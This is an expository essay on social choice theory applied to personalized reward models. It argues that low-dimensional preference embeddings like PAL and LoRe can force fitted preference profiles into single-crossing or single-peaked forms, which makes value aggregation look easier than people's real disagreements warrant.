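# Do learned preference embeddings make value aggregation artificially easy?

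## The question and the voting theory behind it

Preference aggregation is the task of turning many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of methods for doing it. The most familiar method, majority voting, can fail with only three voters and three alternatives. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives ABC, from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them BCA, and voter 3 ranks them CAB. Take the alternatives two at a time and count:

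| Contest | Votes for the alternative named first | Votes for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 |
| B against C | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 |
| C against A | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no best alternative even though each member has one.

A preference profile is the list of everyone's rankings of the same alternatives, here ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority relation shows which alternative in each pair more than half of the people prefer. In this profile, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a circle is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes, and this profile has none.

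When majority preferences form a cycle, they don't determine a winner, so whoever sets the order of voting picks the result. If the three voters choose between two alternatives first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a real example in his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. The US Congress had voted on federal school aid, and the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

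More sophisticated voting rules do not remove the difficulty, because they can choose different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle among three alternatives. The Borda count, which awards points for position in each ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the alternative with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle at its narrowest majority, puts B first.

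Developers of AI systems face this problem when they train a system on the judgments of many people. Increasingly, they represent each person by a few learned numbers and compute that person's preferences from those numbers. If the computed preferences combine without a cycle, the people may actually agree in the ways that prevent one, or the model may have removed the disagreement that would have caused one.

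### Arrow's theorem

Arrow started from the same three-voter paradox and asked whether some method other than majority voting would avoid it. He fixed a set of conditions that any acceptable method should meet. In the form now standard there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the method must give a result for every possible profile, whatever people turn out to prefer.
- Social ordering: the result must be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
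- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking must put it higher too.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A against B may depend only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they place C.

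Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives and at least two people, no method meets all five conditions. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in Condorcet's example. They also strengthen the theorem by proving that any method that meets the other four conditions produces, for some profile, a cycle through all the alternatives, so none of them can be ranked first, last or in between.

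At least one of Arrow's conditions has to be relaxed. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of the later literature to be that one should weaken independence, as the Borda count does. The other option, and the one relevant here, is to give up unrestricted domain.

If three people each rank three alternatives without ties, each has six possible rankings, which makes 216 profiles. Majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. In these, the three people hold ABC, BCA and CAB in some order, or ACB, CBA and BAC in some order. If these 12 are excluded, majority voting returns a proper ranking for each of the remaining 204. It still respects unanimity and independence, and no voter is a dictator, since each is outvoted two to one in some remaining profile. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that every profile be allowed.

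The set of 204 profiles is a domain restriction, a limit on which preference profiles can occur. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) likewise defines a domain restriction abstractly as a set of profiles. The restrictions that theorists study are less arbitrary than removing the twelve bad cases, but they work in the same way.

Arrow required a voting method to handle every possible preference profile because we choose the method before we learn what people prefer. Some profiles can be excluded if we already know something about the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie, where a method need not provide for someone who wants a smaller slice. But this supposed knowledge about the people could be wrong. In 1950 Arrow wrote that majority voting was unsatisfactory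 unless the troublesome patterns of preference "can be ruled out by a priori assumption". A learned model can contain such an assumption without anybody having argued for it or even noticed it.

### How people become lists of numbers

Language models get much of their final training from human comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators truly disagree, fitting a single score becomes preference aggregation rather than estimation. A single score also rules out cycles in advance, because scores on one axis can only produce a ranking.

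A preference embedding represents each person separately. It gives each person and each alternative a learned vector (a short list of numbers), from which one computes the person's preferences. The technique predates its use in language models. Community Notes, which selects the reader-written notes to attach to social media posts, uses a model of this kind. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes how the system gives raters and notes short vectors that capture ideological alignment.

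In the simplest version, the score that a person gives to an alternative is the product of the two vectors: multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice. If s(a) and s(b) are one person's scores for responses a and b, then

P(the person chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

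In an example with two numbers per vector, response a is (2, 0) and response b is (0, 1). Ana's vector is (1, 0.5), so she scores a at 2 and b at 0.5, and the formula predicts that she picks a with probability 82%. Ben's vector is (0.5, 2), so he scores a at 1 and b at 2, and the predicted probability that he picks a is 27%. The same formula can therefore represent opposite preferences over the same two responses.

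The model learns these numbers from recorded choices. Training starts with more or less arbitrary vectors. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.20 if Ana chose a and 1.70 if she chose b. An optimisation routine repeatedly adjusts all the vectors slightly to lower the total penalty over everyone's choices. Since the model uses the same response vectors for Ana and Ben, Ben's choices change what it predicts for Ana.

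For language models, the response vectors usually come from an existing network. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained reward model to compute 4,096 numbers for each response. They reduce these to between one and twenty basis rewards, which are scoring functions shared by all users, and learn weights for each user that combine the basis rewards into a personal score.

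After training, the model can compute any user's ranking of any set of responses, including responses the user never saw. Together, these rankings form a fitted profile. No individual ranking can be circular, because each comes from numerical scores. The majority relation can still be circular. For example, if each of Condorcet's three voters scores the options 3, 2 and 1 in their own order of preference, the majority cycle remains. Numerical scores alone therefore don't prevent cycles, and if a fitted profile has no majority cycles, there must be another reason.

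### The argument

The question arises in practice in the system that Freedman (2026) proposes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. The system learns a personal reward model for each of many annotators and selects some of these models as a "jury". When a user asks something, a language model writes several candidate answers, each juror model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. The annotators themselves never see the candidates. Freedman builds on claims in prior work that a low-dimensional space can capture the diversity of preferences in a population.

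There is a four-step argument that, even if such a jury hardly ever produced a cycle, this would not show that people's values can be combined.

1. On some restricted domains, majority voting gives a consistent ranking.
2. Learned value spaces push fitted profiles into such domains, or into something as convenient.
3. People's actual preferences are not known to lie there.
4. So smooth aggregation in a learned space is weak evidence that people's values are easy to aggregate.

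The first step is established mathematics. Elkind and colleagues survey a family of domains on which cycles are impossible. The best known are single-peaked and single-crossing profiles. In a single-peaked profile, the alternatives lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. In a single-crossing profile, the people can be lined up so that, for any two alternatives, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other.

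The argument depends most on step 2, which is also its least secure step. "Low-dimensional" is easily mistaken for "nearly one-dimensional", and the difference matters a great deal. If people and alternatives are points on a line, and each person prefers whichever alternative is nearer, majority cycles are impossible. Elkind and colleagues note that such cycles can occur in two or more dimensions.

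*Real Preferences Under Arbitrary Norms* (2025) proves that any profile of n people and m alternatives fits into such a space once the number of dimensions reaches n or m − 1, whichever is smaller. For a thousand people, that means two dimensions with three responses and 49 with fifty. The same count holds for the product scores of Ana and Ben, provided the modeller can place the response vectors freely. A model with eight numbers per person can therefore represent every profile when there are three responses, but may not when there are fifty. In a trained model, the response vectors also have to serve every other prompt, so the real limits are probably tighter. Whether step 2 holds thus depends on how the model computes preferences, how many dimensions it has and how it was trained.

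Step 3 is a statement of ignorance, not a claim that people's preferences are full of cycles. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. If the same is true of judgments about AI responses, a fitted profile without cycles may be accurate. But elections are a rather special case, with few candidates and with parties that organise opinion, so it would be rash to assume that judgments about how a chatbot should discuss abortion or grief have the same structure.

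The conclusion in step 4 rests on the rule that an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false. If a model cannot produce a cycle, it will show none whether or not people's preferences contain one, so the absence of a cycle in its output is no evidence about their preferences. Suppose instead that a more flexible model would reveal a cycle in 60% of the populations that have one and would never produce a false one. It would show no cycle for 40% of populations with cycles and for all populations without them, so seeing no cycle would multiply the odds in favour of "no cycles" by 1/0.4, or 2.5. "Weak evidence" can therefore mean anything from no change in the odds to a modest one, depending on how likely the system was to show a cycle if there had been one.

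Engineers could reasonably reply that a deployed system has to give some answer, and that a model that always gives a consistent one is useful even if the model itself creates part of the consistency. This seems largely right as a defence of a design choice, but it doesn't support the claim that the design reveals existing agreement among users, which is the claim at issue.

### Three routes to artificial ease

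Imposed structure is regularity in a fitted profile that comes from the model rather than from people's answers. Aggregation in a learned space is artificially easy when imposed structure makes the fitted profile's majority relation consistent, so that it would have been consistent even if people's own preferences had produced a cycle. For example, if a large population were split equally among Condorcet's three rankings and everyone answered honestly, the majority preferences would form a cycle. Modelling can remove that cycle in three ways, and a single system may use more than one.

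One way aggregation can become artificially easy is that the model's equations may be unable to express users' disagreement. For example, suppose a personalised model has a single basis reward and user weights that cannot be negative. Each user's scores are then the basis scores multiplied by that user's weight, so no two users can rank two responses in opposite orders, and the model can fit at most one of Condorcet's three rankings.

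Eldagla and colleagues show how much this can reduce accuracy. They built a synthetic population in which users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of response pairs. The non-negative model with one basis reward predicted held-out choices 51% of the time, which is chance. A model with one basis reward and weights of either sign reached 89%, and so did the non-negative model once it had two basis rewards. The data therefore contained the information needed to predict most choices, but the non-negative model with one basis reward could not represent it.

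Assumptions about the population can also rule out majority cycles. These let each individual hold any ranking but restrict how many people hold each one. For example, a modeller might assume that users' vectors form a bell curve around an average user, in any number of dimensions. For any two responses, opinions are then spread evenly on either side of the average user's opinion, so the majority agrees with the average user. The majority relation is therefore that user's ranking, which cannot cycle. Such a population can include people with each of Condorcet's three rankings, but the three groups cannot each make up a third of it. Standard reward modelling makes a stronger assumption. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

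Finally, training can lose the disagreement even when the model has room for it and makes no assumption about the population that excludes it. Developers commonly add a penalty that holds each user's numbers close to the average, because a handful of comparisons gives only a noisy estimate of a person's preferences. If the penalty is too strong or the comparisons are too few, the fitted users become nearly identical. Fitting can also blur the differences between alternatives. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that an embedding too coarse to distinguish two responses can hide a cycle that a finer one exposes.

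Loss through fitting is the hardest of these to diagnose, because a model that has lost real disagreement looks much like a model of people who never disagreed. In experiments on real comparisons that illustrate the problem, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal departure from it. On the Community Alignment dataset, setting every personal departure to zero changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the penalty on departures made no difference either, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the penalty had shrunk them too much. When they planted an artificial preference signal in PRISM, a second dataset of real comparisons, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find individual differences of that kind when they exist.

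They add that weaker preferences, or preferences encoded in some other way, could have gone undetected. This matters for voting because a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy could drop individual differences without seeing accuracy fall, and would then be counting the votes of identical voters.

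## Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences

Voters with identical preferences cannot produce a majority cycle, but voters who disagree sharply can also avoid one if their preferences have a certain structure. Voting theorists have concentrated on two such structures, single-peaked profiles, which are defined by an ordering of the alternatives, and single-crossing profiles, which are defined by an ordering of the voters. The two conditions often hold together, but either can hold without the other, and they differ on whose preferences the majority follows.

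### Lining up the alternatives

A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a single left-to-right order such that each person's preference declines in both directions from their favourite. The definition doesn't restrict how a person compares alternatives on opposite sides of the favourite, so two people with the same favourite can still rank the rest differently. Equivalently, for any three alternatives, nobody ranks the one in the middle of the order below both of the others, and this condition is easier to check.

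Suppose three housemates must agree on a thermostat setting, with five settings to choose from.

| Housemate | Ranking of settings in degrees, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ida | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Jon | 18, 19, 20, 21, 17 |
| Kim | 19, 18, 17, 20, 21 |

All three rankings are single-peaked when the temperatures are ordered from cold to hot. Jon would rather be too hot than too cold and Kim the reverse, but neither ranks a setting below both a colder one and a hotter one. Condorcet's profile of ABC, BCA and CAB is not single-peaked on any ordering of the alternatives. Each alternative comes last for one voter, so whichever one is placed in the middle, some voter ranks it below both of the others.

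In 1948, the economist Duncan Black derived the main consequence of single-peaked preferences. With an odd number of voters, majority voting selects the median of the voters' favourites, a result that *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) restates. The proof takes four steps.

1. Sort the n people by their favourites, from left to right. Person (n + 1)/2 is the median person. Call that person's favourite M.
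2. Take any alternative X to the left of M. The median person prefers M to X. Everyone later in the sorted list has a favourite at M or to the right of it, so for them X is further off in the same direction than M, and they prefer M too.
3. Together these people number (n + 1)/2, which is a majority, so M beats X.
4. For an alternative to the right of M, the same argument works with the median person and everyone earlier in the list.

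The housemates' favourites are 17, 18 and 19, so the median, 18, should win, and it does. Jon and Kim prefer it to 17, Ida and Jon prefer it to 19, and all three prefer it to 20 and 21.

The rest of the majority relation is also consistent. If we delete 18 from every ranking, the shortened profile is still single-peaked, so the median of the new favourites beats every remaining alternative. Ida's favourite is now 17, while Jon and Kim both want 19, so 19 comes second. Repeating this gives the full majority ranking: 18, 19, 17, 20, 21. None of the housemates holds that ranking, because different people occupy the median position as alternatives are deleted. Elkind and colleagues give a similar example with four alternatives, and also show that the majority ranking is always single-peaked on the same line as the voters' rankings. With an even number of voters there can be ties, but strict majorities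 still cannot form a cycle.

Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles when the alternatives lie on a line with two ends, but not when they lie on a circle. If people are choosing the time of a daily event, the alternatives lie on a 24-hour circle, and each person's preference may weaken in both directions from a favourite hour. Such preferences are one-dimensional in an ordinary sense, but Condorcet's profile fits on a circle, and Elkind and colleagues report a proof that profiles of this kind can produce any majority relation.

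### Lining up the people

A profile is single-crossing if the people can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives, opinion switches at most once along the order. The switching point may differ from pair to pair.

Income tax is the standard motivation for single-crossing preferences. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, describes a moderately rich person who prefers a high tax rate to a lower one. Anyone poorer gains more from redistribution and so should prefer the higher rate too. People can then be ordered by income, whether or not each person's ranking of tax rates is single-peaked.

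Suppose five residents vote on a local bus tax with five possible levels. Level A is no tax, level E funds a full service, and levels B, C and D fund partial ones.

| Resident | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 (richest) | A B C D E |
| 2 | A B E C D |
| 3 | A E B D C |
| 4 | E D A C B |
| 5 (poorest) | E D C B A |

Opinion switches exactly once on each of the ten pairs of alternatives. For instance, residents 1 to 3 prefer A to E, and residents 4 and 5 prefer E to A. But the profile is far from single-peaked. Resident 3 wants either no tax or a proper service and ranks the halfway level last. If the profile were single-peaked, only the two alternatives at the ends of the line could come last in anyone's ranking, but each of the five levels comes last for somebody.

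The housemates' profile, by contrast, is single-peaked but not single-crossing. When three people are in a single-crossing order, the middle person never disagrees with both of the others about which of two options is better. But Ida is alone in preferring 17 to 18, Kim is alone in preferring 19 to 18, and Jon is alone in preferring 20 to 17, so none of them can be in the middle. Condorcet's profile fails for the same reason, since voter 1 is alone in preferring A to C, voter 2 in preferring B to A, and voter 3 in preferring C to B.

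The two conditions also differ in a way that affects what a model assumes about people. Once the line of alternatives is fixed, one can check single-peakedness one person at a time, whereas single-crossing is a property of the group. Saporiti stresses that single-crossing places no advance restriction on the shape of any individual's ranking. If one person ranks ABCDE and another EDCBA, a third person with any ranking can be placed between them in the ordering of people, because on every pair of alternatives the third person must agree with one of the other two.

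The voting result is also stronger under single-crossing preferences. With an odd number of people, the median person's entire ranking is the majority ranking. If the n people are numbered along the line, the median is person k = (n + 1)/2. When person k prefers X to Y, the people who share that preference form an unbroken stretch that reaches at least one end of the line, so it includes either everyone from person 1 to person k or everyone from person k to person n. Both groups contain k people, which is a majority. The majority therefore agrees with person k on every pair of alternatives, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle because person k's ranking has none.

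Among the residents, person k is resident 3, and the majority ranking is indeed that resident's ranking, AEBDC, so the majority shares resident 3's dislike of half measures. The housemates' group ranking was a composite that none of them held, whereas here one person's ranking gives the result of every pairwise majority vote.

This result came from public economics. James Mirrlees (1971) and Kevin Roberts (1977) noticed that voters may be ordered this way by their preferences on income taxation. Saporiti credits the voting theorem to Roberts and Jean-Michel Grandmont (1978). Several differently worded conditions followed. In *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, Gans and Smart (1996) showed that each one either implies or is equivalent to a general single-crossing condition on rankings.

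Saporiti also gives a condition under which preferences are automatically single-crossing. Suppose people differ only in one number, such as income or productivity, and the alternatives can be ordered so that raising a person's number always increases the advantage of a higher alternative over a lower one. Then ranking people by that number gives a single-crossing order. This condition matters for learned models because some of them describe each person by a single number.

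Single-crossing does imply single-peakedness if every alternative is somebody's favourite. Suppose that person 1, at one end of the line of people, ranks X above Y above Z, and that some person J ranks Y below both X and Z. Let I be someone whose favourite is Y. Person 1 and J both prefer X to Y, but I prefers Y, so I must be further from person 1 than J is. Person 1 and I both prefer Y to Z, but J prefers Z, so J must be further from person 1 than I is. These contradict each other, so J cannot exist, and the preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives are arranged in person 1's order. The argument does not apply to the bus-tax profile because only A and E are anyone's favourite. A chatbot's candidate answers could easily be similar, with several that are nobody's favourite.

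### Points on a line

A profile is one-dimensional Euclidean if people and alternatives can be placed on a number line so that each person ranks nearer alternatives higher. Every such profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing. A person's position is called their ideal point. If X lies to the left of Y, a person prefers X exactly when their ideal point is to the left of the midpoint between X and Y.

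Such a profile is single-peaked because alternatives get worse with distance on either side of each person's ideal point. It is single-crossing because, for any two alternatives X and Y, a single midpoint separates the supporters of X from the supporters of Y.

The two conditions together do not guarantee such positions. In 1964 the psychologist Clyde Coombs published a profile of 16 voters and 6 alternatives that is both single-peaked and single-crossing but has no such representation. In *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015) give a much smaller example, shown here with letters for the alternatives.

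| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C B A D E F |
| 2 | C D B E F A |
| 3 | E D C F B A |

The profile is single-peaked only on the line ABCDEF and its reverse, and the voters are already in a single-crossing order. Suppose suitable positions exist, and let a be the position of A, b the position of B, and so on.

- Voter 1 prefers C to B, and so stands to the right of the midpoint of B and C. The same voter prefers A to D, and so stands to the left of the midpoint of A and D. Hence b + c < a + d.
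- Voter 2 prefers F to A and B to E, so a + f < b + e.
- Voter 3 prefers E to D and C to F, so d + e < c + f.

If we add the three inequalities, each side equals a + b + c + d + e + f. That sum would have to be smaller than itself, so the positions cannot exist.

No smaller example is possible. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (Chen and Grottke, 2018) proves that two voters with single-peaked preferences always have a Euclidean representation. Chen and Grottke also used a computer to generate every profile with up to five alternatives that is both single-peaked and single-crossing, and found a Euclidean representation for each. Two small forbidden patterns characterise single-peaked profiles and another two characterise single-crossing ones, but Chen and colleagues prove that no finite list of patterns characterises Euclidean profiles. Efficient algorithms can still test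 whether a given profile is Euclidean. A model that places people and alternatives on a line and scores by nearness therefore assumes somewhat more than the voting theorems need.

### How much the restrictions exclude

With three people and three alternatives, the restrictions look mild. Of the 216 possible profiles, 204 have no majority cycle. All 204 are single-crossing, because one of the three people always holds the majority ranking and can be placed between the other two. Single-peakedness is stricter and allows only 168 profiles, since it fails in the 48 where each person ranks a different alternative last. The 36 profiles that are acyclic but not single-peaked show that single-peakedness is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary.

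The share of rankings that are single-peaked on a given line falls quickly as the number of alternatives, m, grows. A single-peaked ranking can be built from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until only the favourite is left. This takes m − 1 choices between two ends, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked on that line.

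A single-crossing profile over m alternatives contains at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. Along the line of people, each change in the ranking switches at least one pair of alternatives, and no pair switches twice. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the ranking can change at most that many times. A profile reaches the maximum if it starts with a ranking such as ABCDE and swaps adjacent alternatives one pair at a time, each pair once, until the order is EDCBA.

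| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on a fixed line | Maximum in a single-crossing profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 524,288 | 191 |

If a thousand people each rank ten responses and their profile is single-crossing, they hold at most 46 different rankings between them. Single-peakedness allows up to 512, but it is still very demanding. If just three people ranked ten responses at random, the chance that any ordering of the responses would make all three rankings single-peaked is below 1 in 190,000. People do not rank at random, and whether real profiles come close to either condition is an empirical question. But exact conformity in a large, varied group would be remarkable, so when a fitted profile conforms exactly, the model is an obvious possible cause.

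A profile that is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing may still have a consistent majority relation. Elkind and colleagues describe a weaker condition, due to Amartya Sen, which requires only that no three people rank any three alternatives in Condorcet's circular pattern. With an odd number of voters, this condition rules out majority cycles. It is still stronger than necessary, since three people with circular rankings will rarely decide a majority in a large electorate.

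### Honest voting

Single-peaked preferences also solve the problem of strategic voting, which Arrow's theorem does not address. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, when at least three alternatives can win and people may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship.

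This result does not apply to the median. Ida wants 17 degrees and the median is 18. If she reported a lower favourite, the median would stay at 18, and if she reported one above 18, it could only move further from 17. If the thermostat were instead set to the average of the reported favourites, honest reports of 17, 18 and 19 would give 18, but Ida could get exactly 17 by reporting 14, provided the dial goes that low.

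Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategy-proof rules among those that ask people only for their favourites. If such a rule also treats all n people alike and never chooses an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, it must choose the median of the n favourites and n − 1 fixed ballots, which the designer sets in advance. The three housemates' rule therefore has two fixed ballots. If there is one at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the rule chooses the ordinary median. If both are at 17, it chooses the lowest favourite, and if both are at 21, it chooses the highest. Weymark shows that Moulin did not need to assume that the rule uses only favourites, because the other requirements imply it. Saporiti proves a counterpart for single-crossing preferences, in which each fixed ballot must name an alternative that comes first in at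 least one of the allowed rankings.

Moulin's theorem assumes the line is fixed and known before anyone votes. Elkind and colleagues note that if the reports determine the line, a manipulator might change it. A learned model estimates its line from people's answers, so Moulin's guarantee does not extend to the answers that train the model.

### What a consistent majority leaves out

Suppose 51 people rank three alternatives ABC and 50 rank them CBA. This profile is single-peaked, single-crossing and Euclidean. The majority ranking is ABC, so 50 of the 101 people get the alternative they like least, and the compromise B, which nobody ranks last, loses to A by a single vote. If a hundred decisions divide these people in the same way, the same 50 lose every time. The median is often a moderate outcome, but neither theorem guarantees a minority any protection when few people are in the middle.

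The majority relation also does not depend on how much anyone cares. Each of the 51 might give up one euro to have A instead of B, and each of the 50 might give up a hundred euros for the opposite, but the vote would come out the same. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) shows that when preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, the best rule for total welfare is a sequence of votes in which the majority needed may differ from one alternative to the next. Voting still does not reveal how strongly people feel on a particular occasion, but a designer with statistics about typical strengths can use them to set the thresholds. The scores in a preference embedding are not a reliable substitute for this information, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a large lead in score means that a person would choose the same way almost every time, and people can be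 very consistent about things that hardly matter to them.

Finally, the theorems assume that the options lie on a line, but they don't explain how people come to agree on what that line is. Political theorists call a shared view of the dimension at issue "meta-agreement", and many have hoped that discussion would create it and so lead to single-peaked preferences. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and coherent aggregation* that this view needs qualifying. In their simulations, deliberation tended to bring people closer to single-plateaued preferences, a looser pattern in which a person may have several neighbouring favourites.

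Even if people's rankings fit some line perfectly, that would not show that they had such an agreement. A single ranking of ten alternatives fits 512 different lines, and a whole profile can fit several. Their rankings could also fit a line that none of them would recognise as what the question is about. An analyst who finds a line in the rankings therefore still has to interpret it. If a modeller builds a line into the model instead, that choice is made for all the voters.

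## Learned models that put everyone on one line

The bus-tax voters fall into a single-crossing order because they differ in one number, their income. Some personalised reward models also represent each user by one number, learned from the user's choices. The profile such a model computes is single-crossing regardless of how the users answered, so it cannot contain a majority cycle. Whether a model has this property depends on how many shared components it combines for each user and how the weights on them enter the formula.

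### How PAL and LoRe represent a person

PAL, a framework for "pluralistic alignment", gives each user an ideal point in the space of responses. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, do not learn each ideal point from scratch. They learn K prototypes, which are ideal points that the whole population shares, and place each user at a weighted average of them:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one (simplex weights). With two prototypes and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a user's ideal point lies on the line segment between the prototypes, 30% of the way from the first to the second.

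Distances between raw embeddings may not match people's sense of which responses are alike. PAL therefore learns a function f that carries responses and ideal points into a new space, and it computes choices from squared distances there:

P(the user chooses x over y) = h(‖f(y) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(a)‖²).

Here h is any increasing function that equals one half at zero, such as the Bradley-Terry curve. If x is nearer to the user than y, the difference is positive and the user probably chooses x.

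This version is PAL-A. A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with a product. Each prototype becomes a function g that turns a prompt into a vector. The model uses the user's weights to mix these vectors, then multiplies the result by a response's vector f(y) to score the response.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, has no ideal points. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, compute a user's score for response y to prompt x directly from K basis rewards:

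s(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y).

The weights are again simplex weights. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues make each basis reward a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model computes for a response. They point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, in which each basis reward is the product of one prototype's prompt vector with the response vector. Anything that follows from LoRe's formula therefore also holds for PAL-B, but PAL-A needs a separate argument.

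### Why the models use few dimensions

The model's rank, K, is usually small because each user supplies few comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes 5 to 15 per user as common, and in Bose and colleagues' experiment on PRISM, the average user contributed fewer than four to training. Four choices cannot determine 4,096 separate numbers, but they can help estimate one or two weights if everyone's choices together have already fixed the basis rewards.

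The later conference version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves for a linear f that, once there are enough users to pin down the shared parts, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to K. Without prototypes, it would grow with D, the length of the embedding. The number of users required is on the order of D², or about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so the theorem helps explain why a small K is attractive but gives little assurance that the result applies to existing datasets. In one experiment, though, 20 comparisons from a new user were enough for the model to predict that user's preferences about as well as those of the users it had trained on.

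Raising K can also make predictions worse. In the 2024 simulations, Chen and colleagues found that a model with several prototypes could predict worse than a model with one when users supplied too few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's held-out accuracy fell as they raised its rank on Community Alignment. A developer with sparse data therefore has a sound statistical reason to keep K low, whether or not people's disagreements are simple.

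### One basis reward

With one basis reward and simplex weights, the only possible weight is 1, so all users share one ranking and the model reduces to an ordinary reward model. PAL with one prototype likewise gives every user the same ideal point.

If a user's single weight can be negative, the model can express two rankings of any set of responses, one the reverse of the other. On every prompt, users with positive weights hold the first ranking and users with negative weights hold the second. The majority ranking is that of the larger group. If the groups are the same size, every vote is a tie, but there is still no cycle.

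Eldagla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 200 Community Alignment users five times, each with a different random seed. Only 13 of the 1,000 fitted weights were negative. The model could have represented a large opposing camp, but it put nearly all users on the same side.

They also note that a signed weight on one basis reward v gives the same range of scores as non-negative weights on two basis rewards, v and −v. This explains the matching 89% accuracies on their synthetic population. It also means a one-reward model with signed weights is a special case of the two-reward model.

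### Two basis rewards

With two basis rewards and simplex weights, a single number w describes each user. The first basis reward gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w. For any two responses X and Y to the same prompt, the user's score gap is

s(X) − s(Y) = w · [R₁(X) − R₁(Y)] + (1 − w) · [R₂(X) − R₂(Y)].

The two brackets are the same for every user. As w rises from 0 to 1, the gap moves at a constant rate from the second bracket to the first, so it changes sign at most once. If we line up the users by w, the preference between X and Y therefore switches at most once along the line. This holds for every pair of responses, so the profile is single-crossing. With an odd number of users and no exact ties, the median user's ranking is the majority ranking.

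The proof needs only non-negative weights. If a user's two weights do not sum to one, dividing both by their sum rescales all of that user's scores by the same factor, so the ranking does not change.

Suppose R₁ gives responses A, B and C the scores 3, 2 and 0, and R₂ gives them 0, 2 and 3. Three users have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on R₁.

| Weight on R₁ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
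|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.3 | ABC |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.2 | BAC |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 | CBA |

B beats A, B beats C and A beats C, each by two votes to one. The majority ranking is BAC, the same as the middle user's ranking.

Users prefer A to B if their weight is above 2/3, A to C if it is above 1/2, and B to C if it is above 1/3. These three points divide the line into four segments, with the rankings ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA from the highest weights to the lowest. No weight gives ACB or CAB. If the model assumes that a user's choice of A over B reflects a real preference, it must give that user a weight above 2/3 and infer the ranking ABC, even if the user's real ranking is CAB.

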